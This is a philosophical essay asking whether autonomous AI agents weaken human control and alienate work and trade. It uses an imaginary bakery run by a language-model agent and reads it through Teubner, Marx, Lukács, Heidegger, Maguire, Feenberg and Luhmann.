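# Whether autonomous artificial agents erode human control and alienate social and economic life

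## The question and the terms it is asked in

An autonomous agent is software that chooses among actions and carries them out without a person deciding each one. Such agents trade securities, set prices in online shops, assign delivery jobs and conclude contracts. Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers have worried that these agents make work and trade less human, and that people lose control of what they have built. Both worries are older than computers, and much of the vocabulary for them comes from Karl Marx and Martin Heidegger, who wrote about factories, markets and modern technology.

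The German legal sociologist Gunther Teubner brought the worries about control and alienation together at the end of a 2006 article on animals and software as new actors in law. In *Rights of Non-humans?*, a lightly reworded lecture version, Teubner (2007) argues that animal rights are defensive, because the law brings animals into society to protect them from it. He thinks personifying electronic agents, that is, treating them as actors with deeds of their own, does the reverse. It creates "aggressive new action centers" from which society needs protection. Marx and Heidegger worried about the reification of social relations, in which dealings between people turn into things. Teubner sees things now entering society as if they were persons, which he calls a "socialization of things". He ends by asking whether new constitutional guarantees can counteract the electronic architecture of the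 internet, and whether the transactions that agents run will come "back under human control".

Teubner describes a dynamic of alienation and re-appropriation, which leaves room for people to take back what they have lost, and he gives no verdict here. His contrast also hides a gap, since making things person-like (the socialization of things) does not necessarily make people thing-like (reification). A customer who haggles with a program as though it were a trader has not turned anyone into an object. Some further step has to connect the two. Perhaps the program takes a person's place, so that people who once dealt with each other now deal only with it. Whether that happens is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between trades.

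### Agents in 2006 and in 2026

Agency is a matter of degree. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook reduces the many definitions of agency to eight dimensions, including goal-directedness, flexibility, learning and autonomy, and describes a system by how much it has of each. His main example is a neural network that picks videos to maximise the time a user spends watching. It scores high on goal-directedness because it is trained to maximise a single number. It scores only low to moderate on autonomy because, although it runs without supervision, it acts only when a user prompts it. Crook uses "autonomy" to mean starting to act unprompted. The broader definition given above requires only that no person decides each act, so it covers both the video recommender and a simple stock-ordering program.

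Such software can do much more now than when Teubner wrote. His examples were trading programs that reacted automatically to certain market situations, and contracting software for which American lawyers had recently drafted rules. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two programs form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, and a proposed revision of the commercial code described an electronic agent as a program that works "without review or action by an individual". Software could therefore already act without a human making each decision, but it mostly applied conditions that somebody had written down. Teubner treated software that learns as the harder case for lawyers. The agents of 2026 run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next word of a text and then train further, for instance on human ratings. *An Economy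 of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the aim as software that takes a general instruction, forms a complex plan and carries it out, including any transactions. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could already use a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. Nobody writes the rule by which such an agent chooses one supplier over another. Hadfield and Koh compare designing an agent to drafting a contract, where no wording covers every case, and conclude that even the people who build an agent cannot be sure what it is optimising.

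In 2006 the owner of an imaginary bakery might have bought a program that reordered flour whenever the stock fell below ten sacks. In 2026 she gives a language-model agent access to the till, the bank account and her eight employees' phone numbers, and tells it to keep the shelves full, the waste low and the wage bill under a fixed sum. The agent orders flour from the mill it chooses, changes the price of a loaf during the day and books the shifts. She can read what it has done and switch it off, but most days she does neither.

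### Alienation, reification, control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* describes alienation as "the problematic separation of a subject and object that belong together". People can be separated in this way from their work, its product or one another. The main difficulty is deciding what belongs together. An architect loses nothing by being indifferent to the constitutional ties between New Zealand and the island of Niue, but something has gone wrong if she stops caring about buildings after spending her life on them.

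Theorists disagree about the standard for telling such cases apart. Many appeal to human nature. Whether they find alienation in a society whose institutions frustrate cooperation, for example, can depend on whether they think cooperation is part of human nature. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, whose 2005 book Teubner cites in his closing passage, tries to do without a theory of human nature. She asks whether people can relate to what they do as their own, and she counts a sense of powerlessness as one way they fail to. So whether the bakery's booking system alienates anyone depends partly on whether talking over a shift with the boss is part of good work or just a nuisance that the agent has removed.

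The encyclopedia also distinguishes the alienation that people feel from an objective kind that can exist whether or not they feel it. On the objective view, a baker who is happy with the booking system may still have lost something. Surveys of job satisfaction are therefore relevant, but they cannot show on their own whether people are alienated.

Reification, a related idea, means treating relations between people, or people themselves, as things with properties and laws of their own. Honneth's *Reification* (2006) takes the classic formula from the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, for whom "a relation between people has taken on the character of a thing". People may see objects only as chances of profit, each other only as the objects of a profitable deal, or their own talents as resources to put into the calculation. Honneth objects that Lukács uses one word for very different attitudes.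 The objection matters for agents because software might encourage one of these attitudes without affecting the others. The bakery's owner, for example, could come to think of her staff as hours to fill while still caring a good deal about bread.

Teubner leaves the term "human control" undefined. People control an agent to the extent that its behaviour follows aims and limits they have set, and that they can find out what it is doing and change or stop it. They need not decide every act. We also need to specify which people have control, because control by one person may be of no use to another. Crook calls a system adversarial towards a person if it behaves as if maximising a measure that depends on her acting against her own considered goals. A video recommender may keep a viewer watching for an evening that she meant to spend otherwise, and in doing so serve exactly the aim the company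 trained it for. The company still controls it. In the bakery, likewise, the owner's control over the agent shows little about what her employees or customers can do about it.

### Dehumanised life and lost control

The claim that agents dehumanise social life can be true even if they don't weaken human control, and vice versa, though the two claims are easily confused.

Suppose a bakery owner has excellent control over the agent that writes her staff rosters. She reads and understands every roster, overrules it when she likes, and gets what she asked for, which is the cheapest week the law allows. A baker who used to ask her for a free Saturday, and stay to talk, now enters a request and receives a yes or a no. Work at the bakery has become more impersonal, even though the owner has lost no control.

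Much simpler machines have produced a similar split. In the mid-1880s the reaper manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on new pneumatic moulding machines for his Chicago foundry. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner 1980), drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne, reports that the machines made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick wanted them to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the local union. He abandoned the machines after three years, and by then the union was finished. The machines made no choices, so they were not agents, and breaking a union is not quite the same as treating people as things. Still, the workers lost heavily even though the owner kept control of his equipment throughout.

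Suppose instead that the bakery's owner settles the shifts herself, over coffee, and leaves only flour and prices to the agent. After some months she cannot say why rye bread costs more on Thursdays, or why the orders have moved to a mill two hundred kilometres away, and her attempts to correct this do not last. She is losing control of her business, though nobody in it treats anyone else as a thing. Hadfield and Koh describe a version of this for a whole market. They expect shopping agents to capture their users' wishes imperfectly. The errors cancel out if they are random and independent and each buyer is small. But if many agents favour the same marketplaces, or a third party manipulates them, prices may stop reflecting what people want. This would be a serious loss of collective control, and it could happen even among people who are on good terms with one another.

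On some accounts, however, loss of control is itself a kind of alienation. Jaeggi's account includes powerlessness, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* (1998) applies the word to citizens who feel cut off from politics and unable to influence it. The owner who no longer understands her own prices may well be alienated from her business in this sense. Philosophers in the tradition of Hegel and Marx use the term "fetishism" when human creations escape their makers' control and come to dominate them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats fetishism as only one form of alienation. Two sisters who despise each other after a family quarrel are also alienated, though nothing they made has come to dominate them. The two claims are therefore clearly separate only if "dehumanise" refers to how people deal with one another. If it covers every kind of alienation, they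 overlap, and evidence that workers feel powerless will seem to support both, even though it may not show whether their employer can steer the software.

### What "necessarily" can mean

The boldest critics of agents hold that agents necessarily dehumanise or necessarily escape control. This could mean that the loss follows from the concept of an agent, as being unmarried follows from being a bachelor. This reading has some plausibility for control if no person decides each act, but it requires equating control with deciding each act. By that standard, the bakery's owner would never have controlled a human shift manager either. The reading is less plausible for dehumanisation, because the definition of an agent contains nothing about how people treat one another. A single agent that did its job without changing how people treat one another would refute it.

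On a more modest reading, the loss depends on particular conditions, such as competition between firms or private ownership. Winner distinguishes two claims about technologies and social arrangements. Some writers hold that a technology requires certain arrangements, roughly as a car requires wheels, which is a practical rather than a logical necessity. Others say only that a technology is strongly compatible with some arrangement, as advocates of solar power say of solar panels and local democracy.

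Winner finds Marx and Friedrich Engels at odds over whether workers' subjection comes from the machinery itself or from the capitalist form of industry. Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill would impose its discipline even on workers who owned it, because the steam engine fixes the timing of the work. Marx argued in *Capital* that modern machinery makes the old division of labour technically obsolete, but that capitalist industry brings it back in a worse form. Applied to the bakery, Engels's argument implies that a cooperative of bakers would be as subject to the agent's roster as employees are. Marx's implies that one should look at who owns the agent and what they want from it. Comparing similar agents under different owners could show which argument is right, at least in principle.

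Winner also cautions that any practical necessity is relative to a goal, usually keeping a system running smoothly. People tend to let that goal crowd out all others, answering other concerns with "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". When the owner says she has to leave the rosters to the agent, she may mean only that she would earn less if she didn't.

On the mildest reading, the losses come from bad design, and "necessarily" is the wrong word. Winner cites the historian David Noble's work on two automated systems for machine tools, which were built from similar components but affected the power of managers and workers on the shop floor very differently. He also cites buildings and buses that shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect, until a political movement forced engineers to redesign them. The bakery's agent could be designed to propose a roster for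 the staff to settle, give a reason for every price, and ask before placing any order above a certain sum.

Such a design might not last. Winner argues that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology first arrives, and less as they invest money and equipment in it and form habits around it. Competition can also reduce that freedom. If the bakery across the street lets its agent decide everything, sells bread a little cheaper and draws customers away, the owner cannot afford to keep the design, despite knowing it is better. The problem then no longer lies in the design, and the reading that attributes it to competition is more convincing.

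## Reification in Marx, Lukács and Heidegger

If competition or ownership causes the harm and software is only a tool, the same harm should occur without software. Marx's earliest account of alienation describes such a case, and machines play almost no part in it.

### Estranged labour

Marx begins his account of estranged labour in the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* with what he calls an economic fact, that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce. As a forecast of wages this was wrong, since industrial workers' pay rose a great deal over the following century. That does not refute his argument, which depends on who owns the product and directs the work. All production involves what Marx calls objectification, in which labour takes a lasting form in an object. Estrangement happens when the object belongs to someone else and adds to a power that its maker has to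 obey.

Marx derives four kinds of estrangement from this. A baker who works for a wage, for example, is estranged from his product because the loaves belong to the owner, and the money they bring in becomes the capital on which next week's work depends. He is also estranged from the work itself, which he does under direction and for the pay, and he feels at home only when it is over. Marx infers this second estrangement from the first, since nobody could face his own product as a stranger's unless he had already been making it as a stranger's. The baker is also estranged from what Marx calls his species-being, meaning what distinguishes humans as a kind. Unlike animals, people can produce things when they need nothing, and can care whether the result is beautiful, but the baker makes bread to pay the rent even if he could take that kind of interest in it. Finally, he is estranged from other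 people, because each person sees the others from his own place in the same arrangement.

Marx then asks who the product belongs to, if not the worker. He rules out nature and the gods, for whom the Egyptians seemed to build their temples, which leaves other people. If work is a torment to one person, he reasons, it must give satisfaction to another. On this view, the baker's estrangement is fundamentally a relation to the person who owns the agent that books the bakery's shifts and who profits from the roster, and the agent itself cannot be the power that the baker faces.

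The elimination is too quick because it assumes that someone gains by every such loss and is in charge, but a process could hurt workers without anyone controlling it. Marx himself says that estrangement also affects employers, in a different form, and the manuscript breaks off just as he turns to them.

Marx also doubts the obvious remedies. He thinks private property results from estranged labour, much as the gods result from human confusion, and that the two reinforce each other only later. Higher wages would therefore be "better payment for the slave", and equal wages would make society as a whole an abstract capitalist. If the bakery's staff bought the business but went on working only for the wage, much of their estrangement would remain.

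### Commodity fetishism

In his later work, Marx describes the process that nobody steers. His account of the fetishism of commodities in *Capital* (1867) can be set out in six steps.

1. People produce goods independently of one another, for sale.
2. They come into social contact only when they exchange those goods.
3. How one person's work counts beside another's therefore shows only as a ratio between goods, so many loaves to the sack of flour.
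4. Once the ratios settle, they look like natural properties of the goods. A ton of iron seems to be worth two ounces of gold in the way that a pound of iron weighs the same as a pound of gold.
5. The ratios nevertheless keep changing, whatever the producers want or foresee, and the producers have to adapt.
6. So what people do together confronts them as a movement of things, which rules them.

Marx adds that labour-time ultimately governs the ratios, a theory of value that few economists now accept. The six steps require only that prices move regardless of what any single producer wants, so they don't depend on this theory.

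No one in this story is making a mistake that better information would correct. Marx compares discovering what lies behind value to discovering the gases in air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. Lotz (2013), in *Reification through Commodity Form or Technology*, makes this point against writers who treat reification as a false belief. In his reading, social relations in a market society really do become more like things, because people deal with one another through goods and money. If so, an agent that gave the bakery's owner a clear reason for every change in the price of flour would leave her just as dependent on that price.

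The argument also bears on Teubner's contrast between reification and the newer "socialization of things". In Marx's account the two happen together. He says that producers have "material relations between persons and social relations between things", and the goods take on a social life because the people have no other dealings with one another. Reification and the socialization of things may therefore be linked, but only where people have lost direct contact. When a bakery's agent buys flour from a mill's agent, the baker and the miller no longer meet even to make the exchange, which goes further than anything Marx described, though the link would not hold if they still met socially.

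Marx checks the argument against cases without commodity production. Robinson Crusoe keeps a ledger of his hours and knows how much labour his goods took. A peasant family divides its tasks by age, sex and season. A medieval serf knows exactly how much of his labour goes to his lord. Finally, Marx imagines an association of free people who work to a common plan. Fetishism is absent from all four cases, but the serf is still unfree, so personal relations at work can be oppressive without it. In a bakery where the boss shouts at the staff, the relations are plain to see, yet an employee might well prefer the app.

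### The machine and its owner

Later in *Capital Volume One*, Marx discusses two descriptions of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the system. In one, workers of many kinds work together to tend a set of machines with skill. In the other, the factory is "a vast automaton" with mechanical and intellectual organs, including the workers. Ure thought the two descriptions were equivalent, but Marx replies that the first could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits its use by capital.

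Marx then traces how workers become organs of the machine. A craftsman moves his tool, but once the tool is part of a machine, his skill passes to the machine too, and he has to follow its motion as the "living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. Since the motion no longer starts with him, the owner can replace him at any time without stopping the work. His job may be physically lighter, but it becomes "a sort of torture" because it has lost its interest. A book of fines replaces the slave-driver's whip, and the knowledge of how the whole process fits together now lies with the master and in the machinery.

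Something similar could happen in the bakery without any new machinery at the ovens. Suppose the head baker used to judge how many loaves to bake on a wet Tuesday and who works well with whom, and the agent now estimates both. He can still bake, but he is easier to replace and has lost the interesting part of his work. Some agents hire people themselves, which makes Ure's second description more literally true than it was in the 1830s.

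Marx does not blame the machine for this. He says that machinery in itself shortens the working day and lightens the work, but that it lengthens the day and makes the work more intense when capitalists use it. Workers needed "both time and experience" to stop smashing looms and attack the way their owners used them. He accuses economists of the opposite confusion, because they treat anyone who complains about the capitalist use of machinery as an enemy of machinery itself. He compares them to Dickens's murderer Bill Sikes, who blames the knife and then asks how civilisation would manage without knives.

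The same chapter contains evidence that the distinction is less clean than the joke suggests. Marx says one could write a history of inventions made since 1830 solely to give capital weapons against its workers. He quotes the engineer James Nasmyth, who introduced self-acting tools after the long strikes of 1851 and cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750. A machine designed to make skilled workers unnecessary, as McCormick's moulding machines were, still does so under a new owner. A workers' cooperative that inherited the bakery's agent might have to rebuild it before the change of owner made much difference.

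Some discipline would remain. Marx calls the factory code a "capitalistic caricature" of the regulation of work that any large cooperative enterprise needs. The cooperative would therefore still have a roster, but its members, unlike employees, could change the rules the agent uses to draw it up, provided they understood those rules.

### Calculation and the spectator

In *History & Class Consciousness*, Lukács (1923) extends Marx's analysis of the factory to the rest of society. He builds on Marx's chapter on fetishism, adding an account of calculation. He could not have known Marx's 1844 manuscripts, which were not published until 1932.

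When people produce almost everything for sale, firms have to compare costs, which they can do only by treating different people's labour as amounts of the same thing, measured in hours. To predict the hours accurately, a firm breaks the work into small operations and studies each one. Lukács is thinking of Taylorism, the timing and analysis of workers' movements, named after the engineer Frederick Taylor. Calculation now determines how the operations fit together, where once the product did, as when everything a joiner did in a week went into making a table.

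The same thing then happens to the worker. The calculation uses a few of his capacities, and his other individual traits count as "mere sources of error". Workers are now connected by the system that coordinates them rather than by a common job. Lukács quotes Marx as saying that, over any given hour, one worker now counts for as much as the next. He says that time of this kind has frozen into something like space, a container that managers fill with measured performances.

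Someone in this position can do little except watch, so Lukács calls their attitude contemplative, even though they may be very busy. In *The Marxism of the Early Lukacs*, Stedman Jones highlights Lukács's claim that people in general come to behave like a worker facing a machine, "whose functions he controls while he contemplates it". They can learn the laws of the process and profit from them, but their actions don't alter those laws.

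This description fits the bakery's owner better than a Victorian mill hand, who had little time to contemplate anything. She reads the agent's log in the evening, changes one limit, and waits to see what happens to the price of rye bread. By any ordinary standard she is in charge, yet she has become a spectator of her own business who can adjust a few settings. Lukács can explain her position in a way that the argument of 1844 could not, because that argument treated the owner simply as the person who gains.

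Lukács insists that reification is specific to modern capitalism. Egyptian canal works and Roman mines used standardised mass labour and treated people far more brutally, but they were isolated cases in societies that organised the rest of life differently. Reification in his sense requires a "free" worker, who owns his capacity to work and sells it like any other commodity, and a society that meets all its wants through the market. The remedy therefore also involves the whole society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg (György) Lukács* describes his Marxism as a vision of a society that consciously transforms itself, with people making their own history instead of observing its laws.

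But much of what Lukács describes seems to come from calculation, which does not need a market. A public hospital, for example, times its operations even though it sells nothing to its patients. In Marx's sketch of an association of free people, the members also count hours to divide up the work and, Marx supposes for the sake of comparison, to settle each member's share of the product. Marx still thinks their relations would be "perfectly simple and intelligible". For him, counting is harmless if the people counted have made the plan. If Lukács thinks counting people is enough to turn them into things, he has no good reason to confine the diagnosis to capitalism.

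### Enframing

Martin Heidegger doesn't confine reification to capitalism. His essay "The Question Concerning Technology", published in 1954, opens with the common view that technology is a means to human ends. He accepts that this definition is correct, but it covers both a hand plane and a power station, so it doesn't explain what changed between them. It also implies that people must learn to handle technology properly and keep control of it.

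Heidegger himself proposes that a technology involves a way in which things show up for people. The sails of an old windmill turn when the wind happens to blow, but at a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, the river shows up as a supply of water pressure, which engineers can convert into current, store and send wherever there is demand. Similarly, an airliner on the runway counts only as something ready to take off. Heidegger calls such things standing-reserve, or stock on call. Enframing (*Gestell*), his name for the way of revealing under which everything comes to show up as standing-reserve, is neither a machine nor something that anyone introduced.

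People become stock too, as in Heidegger's example of a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did. The timber industry now has him on call, whether he knows it or not, because paper mills need cellulose and magazines need paper. He carries no machine and may love the forest, but he and the trees now have their place in a different order.

The wish to master technology is therefore part of the problem. Someone who notices all this and resolves to get technology back under control is still treating it as one more thing to secure and direct, which is the attitude they wanted to escape. Heidegger observes that this wish grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. He would have seen Teubner's question, whether humans will regain control of the transactions that agents run, as part of the same pattern.

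Heidegger denies preaching fatalism, and he does not want people to smash machines. He hopes for a freer relation to technology, in which people see enframing (*Gestell*) as one way among others for things to show up, and he looks to art for help. Eldred's *Capital and Technology* (1995), which translates *Gestell* as "set-up", explains this hope through two German words. *Überwindung*, or overcoming, means leaving one stage behind for a higher one, as Marxists expect to do with capitalism. *Verwindung*, which Eldred renders as twisting or getting over, means gaining some distance from a way of thinking that still influences you. Heidegger generally distrusts the first and hopes for the second, though Eldred notes that he uses the language of overcoming in his *Letter on "Humanism"* of 1946.

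That letter contains Heidegger's main comments on Marx. He praises Marx for reaching, through the experience of alienation, into "an essential dimension of history". But he also finds in Marx's materialism the idea that everything there is appears as material for labour, which he considers already the technological outlook. In his view, a united working class in command of production would be humanity asserting itself without limit. Eldred thinks this criticism rests on a thin reading of Marx. Heidegger seems to have relied mostly on the manuscripts of 1844, and the word "capital" does not occur in the letter.

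### The bakery read both ways

Marx, Lukács and Heidegger could all agree that the bakery's flour, oven time, staff and customers have become quantities that the agent draws on as needed. They disagree about why this has happened, and therefore about what would help.

On the Marxian reading, the agent treats the bakers as hours because of a social order in which the owner buys their labour and has to sell bread at a price that nobody in particular sets. Marx says that fetishism is "inseparable from the production of commodities" but vanishes as soon as we come to other forms of production. So reification follows necessarily only under production for the market, where it happens however considerate the owner is. In an association that produced to a common plan, the same agent could draw up the same roster without reifying anyone, because the bakers would have decided together what the roster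 was for.

On the Heideggerian reading, even if the bakers owned the agent, voted on its targets and stopped selling bread altogether, they would still appear as hours to be called up, only now by one another. The owner's attempts to regain control would also fail. If she bought software to monitor the agent, she would add the agent itself to the stock of things to supervise and optimise. This necessity is also conditional, since Heidegger thinks that things appeared differently to the Greeks and may do so again. But the condition is a whole epoch's understanding of what it is for anything to exist, so the necessity might as well be unconditional for anyone who has to decide next month whether to install an agent.

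Neither reading supports the claim that agents necessarily dehumanise people. For Marx, an agent would be harmless in the right social order. For Heidegger, enframing was already well established in the age of the hydroelectric dam, and a town that banned agents would remain under it. Both would see an agent as a symptom of an existing condition, or at most as something that makes it worse.

A kitchen that gives its meals away, run by unpaid volunteers with an agent that schedules them and orders the food, would help to distinguish the two theories. Marx's theory predicts that the volunteers will understand their relations to one another perfectly well, as the peasant family does. Heidegger's implies that they will sooner or later appear as capacity. A researcher could check whether volunteers still swap shifts as a favour or only through the system, but it is unclear what observation would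 count against Heidegger. If the volunteers got on well, he could say that, like the forester, they were at the system's disposal without knowing it. Marx's claim is more useful because it would be easier to show wrong.

Lotz tries to keep both the Marxist and Heideggerian analyses and work out how they connect. He complains that followers of Heidegger go from saying that people are available on demand to saying that they are commodities, although a commodity also needs exchange and a price. Volunteer firefighters on a call-out list, for example, are available but are not bought or sold. Heidegger's examples often involve industries and markets, but his concept of enframing can't explain why these exist. Lotz also criticises the Marxist tradition for tending to reduce technology to an instrument. Combining the analyses seems right, but it leaves open what to change first.

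### Markets were impersonal already

An obvious reply to all three writers is that trade has always been fairly impersonal. Maguire (2022) develops this reply in *Efficient Markets and Alienation*, arguing that efficient markets alienate people from one another even without software.

Maguire defines alienation as a state in which social or psychological structures stop people from engaging with something in a worthwhile way, which here means caring about the people one serves. To care about someone, you must be moved by the fact that your action would meet their needs, and not just by what you will get for it. Maguire finds the best form of the usual moral defence of profit-seeking in the philosopher Joseph Heath. On this defence, managers should pursue their own firm's profit, without colluding on prices or misleading buyers about quality, because a system in which everyone does so uses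 scarce resources efficiently. Maguire argues that this commitment excludes other motives, so a manager who keeps to it cannot also act directly on a customer's need. The market motive itself cannot count as care either, since a baker who bakes rye because the price of rye bread has risen is not responding to anyone's hunger.

Maguire argues that care is lost in markets even when political institutions are benevolent, or even thoroughly socialist, and people pursue profit out of public spirit and with full respect for each other. He compares this loss to walking through the Highlands without enjoying the view. He does not conclude that anyone should abolish markets, because nobody yet knows how to design a replacement.

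If he is right, the agent in the bakery is only partly responsible for the loss of care, because it can't remove care that an efficient market has already shut out. His result also counts against the idea that changing who owns firms would be enough, since the problem he describes would persist in a market of cooperatives. A Marxist can accept this, because the fetishism argument also starts from production for exchange, without reference to who owns the firm.

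Actual bakeries, however, are not efficient in the sense that the argument requires. The owner keeps back a loaf for a pensioner who comes late, or gives an extra shift to an employee who is short of money. Maguire's argument concerns people who act as the efficiency models prescribe, and he points out that those models do not support a system of mixed motives. So whatever care there is in ordinary trade is found where real shops depart from the model. A human shopkeeper departs from it all the time, through kindness or because she hasn't done the sums. An agent instructed to keep waste low and the wage bill under a fixed sum may eliminate these departures. This would be a real loss and the agent would be its immediate cause, but its size depends on how much slack there was before and on what the owner told the agent to do with it.

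### Whether design matters

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied with the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse, objects that Heidegger's theory is too coarse because it places nearly every modern device under enframing and gives no reason to prefer one to another. Devices that do the same job can affect people quite differently, often because of a struggle over their design. One of Feenberg's cases is Minitel, a network of terminals that the French telephone service gave to households in the 1980s for looking up information. Users began sending messages to one another on it, and the operators had to adapt. The users had changed the purpose of a modern technology while continuing to use it.

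A follower of Heidegger can reply that this argument is too narrow, because enframing concerns how anything at all appears to us. People who argue over the features of a terminal already agree that it is there for use. On this view, it matters little whether an agent imposes a roster or proposes one for the staff to settle.

The reply saves the theory but makes it less useful. It matters to the bakers whether the agent decides or proposes, and a view that ignores this difference is little help in judging whether agents make working life worse. David Noble's two systems for machine tools, built from similar parts, also suggest that such differences matter. Heidegger's account is still a strong objection to the hope that a well-designed control panel would settle the matter, because the owner might get everything she asks for from the panel and still come to see her staff entirely through it.

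### Whether people have an essence to lose

In 1844, Marx argued that people are estranged from free, conscious activity, which he took to be the character of the species. Critics answer that this picks one admirable way of living and calls it human nature. Many people would prefer dull work and long free evenings, and it is unclear what authority Marx has to tell them that they are estranged from themselves.

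Eldred notes that the term "species-being" disappears from Marx's later writings, where Marx describes people as they are under definite social relations and measures capitalism against a possibility that capitalism itself has produced. In his argument about fetishism, Marx likewise needs no view of human nature to show that producers are ruled by prices that arise from their own activity. But to show that this is bad, he needs a further premise, even if it is only that people would want a say.

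Jaeggi responds by asking only whether people can relate to what they do as their own. One of her examples is a young academic who takes a post, marries because the tax rules favour it, has a child and moves to a suburb because flats in the city are expensive. No step was forced on him and none was unreasonable, yet he finds that his life is going on without him. Her test doesn't assume that suburbs are against human nature, since he could have led the same life and related to it as his own. In the bakery, the test is whether the owner and her staff can still relate to what happens there as something they are doing. The head baker, with his long evenings, may pass, while the owner may fail even though her every adjustment to the agent was sensible.

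Honneth, as Lotz reports him, holds instead that people relate to one another with sympathy and involvement before they take up any neutral, observing attitude, and that reification consists in forgetting this. His account still makes a claim about human nature, but only about which attitude comes first, and a psychologist could in principle test that claim on infants. The account also explains why the owner who thinks of her staff as hours is making a kind of mistake, since she could not have learned to count them as hours without first knowing them as people.

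Lotz thinks both answers lose too much of Marx's account by treating reification as people's failure to recognise what is there, when Marx was describing how a market society works. If the owner remembered tomorrow that her bakers are people, she would still have to match the price charged across the street. Honneth argues, however, that Marxists can't explain forms of reification such as racism, which are not a matter of buying and selling. He also mentions human trafficking, which is a poor example for him because, as Lotz remarks, the German word for it, *Menschenhandel*, means trade in humans.

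The two sides seem to answer different questions. Lotz explains why the owner acts as she does, while Honneth and Jaeggi explain what is wrong with it. Maguire shows that explaining what is wrong takes little philosophical theory. He drops the appeal to self-realisation, which he finds unsatisfying, and argues instead that it is good for people to care about one another while they work, and to know that they do. Someone who rejects even this claim will not be worried by the bakery, but most people accept it, so the argument can proceed without a theory of the human essence.

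### Language models and general machines

Recent writers have applied these theories to language models. Nieto, in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, combines Marx's ideas with those of the sociologist Elena Esposito, who holds that communication happens when a receiver finds something informative, whether or not the sender understood it. On her view, a language model, which recombines traces of what people have written, can take part in communication without any intelligence of its own.

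Nieto argues that a language model is an objectification in Marx's sense. Like a loaf or a loom, it gives lasting form to a human capacity, in this case the language of countless unidentifiable writers. Their words reach the user without context or author, so the user seems to be conversing with a machine but is really relating to all those people. This closely resembles commodity fetishism, in which a social relation between people appears as a property of a product. Users credit the model with an eloquence that comes from others. Under capitalism, Nieto says, this objectification becomes alienation, because human capacities return in a form that dominates the people they came from. He proposes that people collectively reappropriate the technology.

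The paper is a theoretical argument and reports no new observations. Many of the effects that Nieto describes have no evident connection with capitalism. People write by selecting and revising suggestions instead of composing, models tend to produce smooth wording and resolve ambiguities that a writer might have wanted to keep, and users learn to phrase their requests in the way that works. A publicly owned model trained by the same method would presumably have the same effects. The diagnosis does depend on ownership where it concerns who profits from the writers' work and who can alter the system. A new owner could remedy those problems, but the flattening of prose would require a different design or people who edit the output. Nieto does welcome readers and writers who restore the ambiguity.

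A machine that could do any job would raise another problem for the Marxian theory. The power loom took over one skill, so a displaced weaver could look for a different trade, though Marx was scathing about the trades open to him. If machines could learn any trade, there would be none left to move to. Some Marxists see hope in this, because machines might do all the drudgery and leave people free for the activity that Marx prized. But such a machine would need the abilities that make human workers adaptable. If those abilities entitle people to freedom from forced labour, it is hard to see why the machine should do forced labour for them. If they do not, human work must involve something that the machine lacks, and the theory must explain what that is. This brings back the question of a human essence, which the later Marx, Jaeggi and Maguire had each tried to do without.

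## When software counts as an actor: systems theory and the proposal of partial legal status

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) developed a theory of society that avoids the question of a human essence because it does not count people as parts of society. Teubner's worry about "new action centers" grew out of this theory, and he has since used the theory to propose a limited legal status for software.

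### Society as communication

Luhmann holds that society consists only of communications, each of which combines information, utterance and understanding. Information is what someone conveys, out of everything they might have conveyed. Utterance is their choice to convey it, in those words and at that moment. Understanding happens when a receiver distinguishes the information from the utterance. If a baker tells the owner that the second oven is cold, she can respond to the information by checking the oven, or to the utterance by wondering why he is only telling her now. Communication takes place even if she misunderstands him, but not if she doesn't hear him, however clearly he spoke.

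Her answer can then take up only what he said, because his thoughts never enter the conversation. Luhmann concludes that minds and society are separate systems. Thoughts lead to further thoughts, and communications lead to further communications. He called this self-production autopoiesis, a word he borrowed from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. The systems still depend on each other. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) explain in *From intelligence to autopoiesis* that language connects them without carrying meaning across, so communication would be impossible without minds even though minds cannot communicate. People, with their bodies and thoughts, therefore belong to the environment of society.

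Participants in a conversation need to know whom to answer, so they treat some events as somebody's acts. For Luhmann, being treated as the source of acts is all that makes something an actor. A person, in his sense, is a name in communication that others can address and attach expectations to, and Teubner notes that the Latin *persona* meant a mask. Organisations become actors in the same way. A firm, on this view, is a chain of messages rather than a group of people. It becomes an actor when the messages describe the chain as a unit, such as "the bakery", and people treat certain events as things the bakery has done. Whether this happens depends on its surroundings. In Teubner's example, states became actors because war and diplomacy required something that could negotiate.

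So nobody has to look inside a thing to find out whether it is an actor. In 1522 the church court at Autun, in Burgundy, tried the local rats for destroying the barley crop. Their lawyer won by default on a procedural argument, because the judges could not agree how long to give the rats to appear. Teubner mentions over two hundred well-recorded animal trials in western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. He argues that the number of recognised actors has varied with how societies organise themselves, not with scientific progress. The trials suggest that attribution is a matter of convention. But conventions can be unreasonable, so people's treatment of software as an actor does not settle whether they should treat it as one.

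### From organisations to software

Luhmann recognised only humans and organisations as actors. To treat something as a full partner in communication, people must presume that it understands them and that it presumes they understand it. Organisations meet this condition because their decisions are themselves communications. Luhmann thought that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols but does not form meaning, so computers do not meet it.

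Teubner replies that the presumption can be useful even when it is false. A miller who sells flour to the bakery's agent cannot work out what causes its replies, but if he treats it as a trading partner, he can quote a price, see the response and adjust. Sociologists call this situation double contingency, in which each side could act otherwise and each side's choice depends on the other's. The miller is still uncertain, but now about what to ask next, which he can deal with. Teubner compares this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behavior by supposing that it acts rationally, though Teubner doesn't require the partner to be rational.

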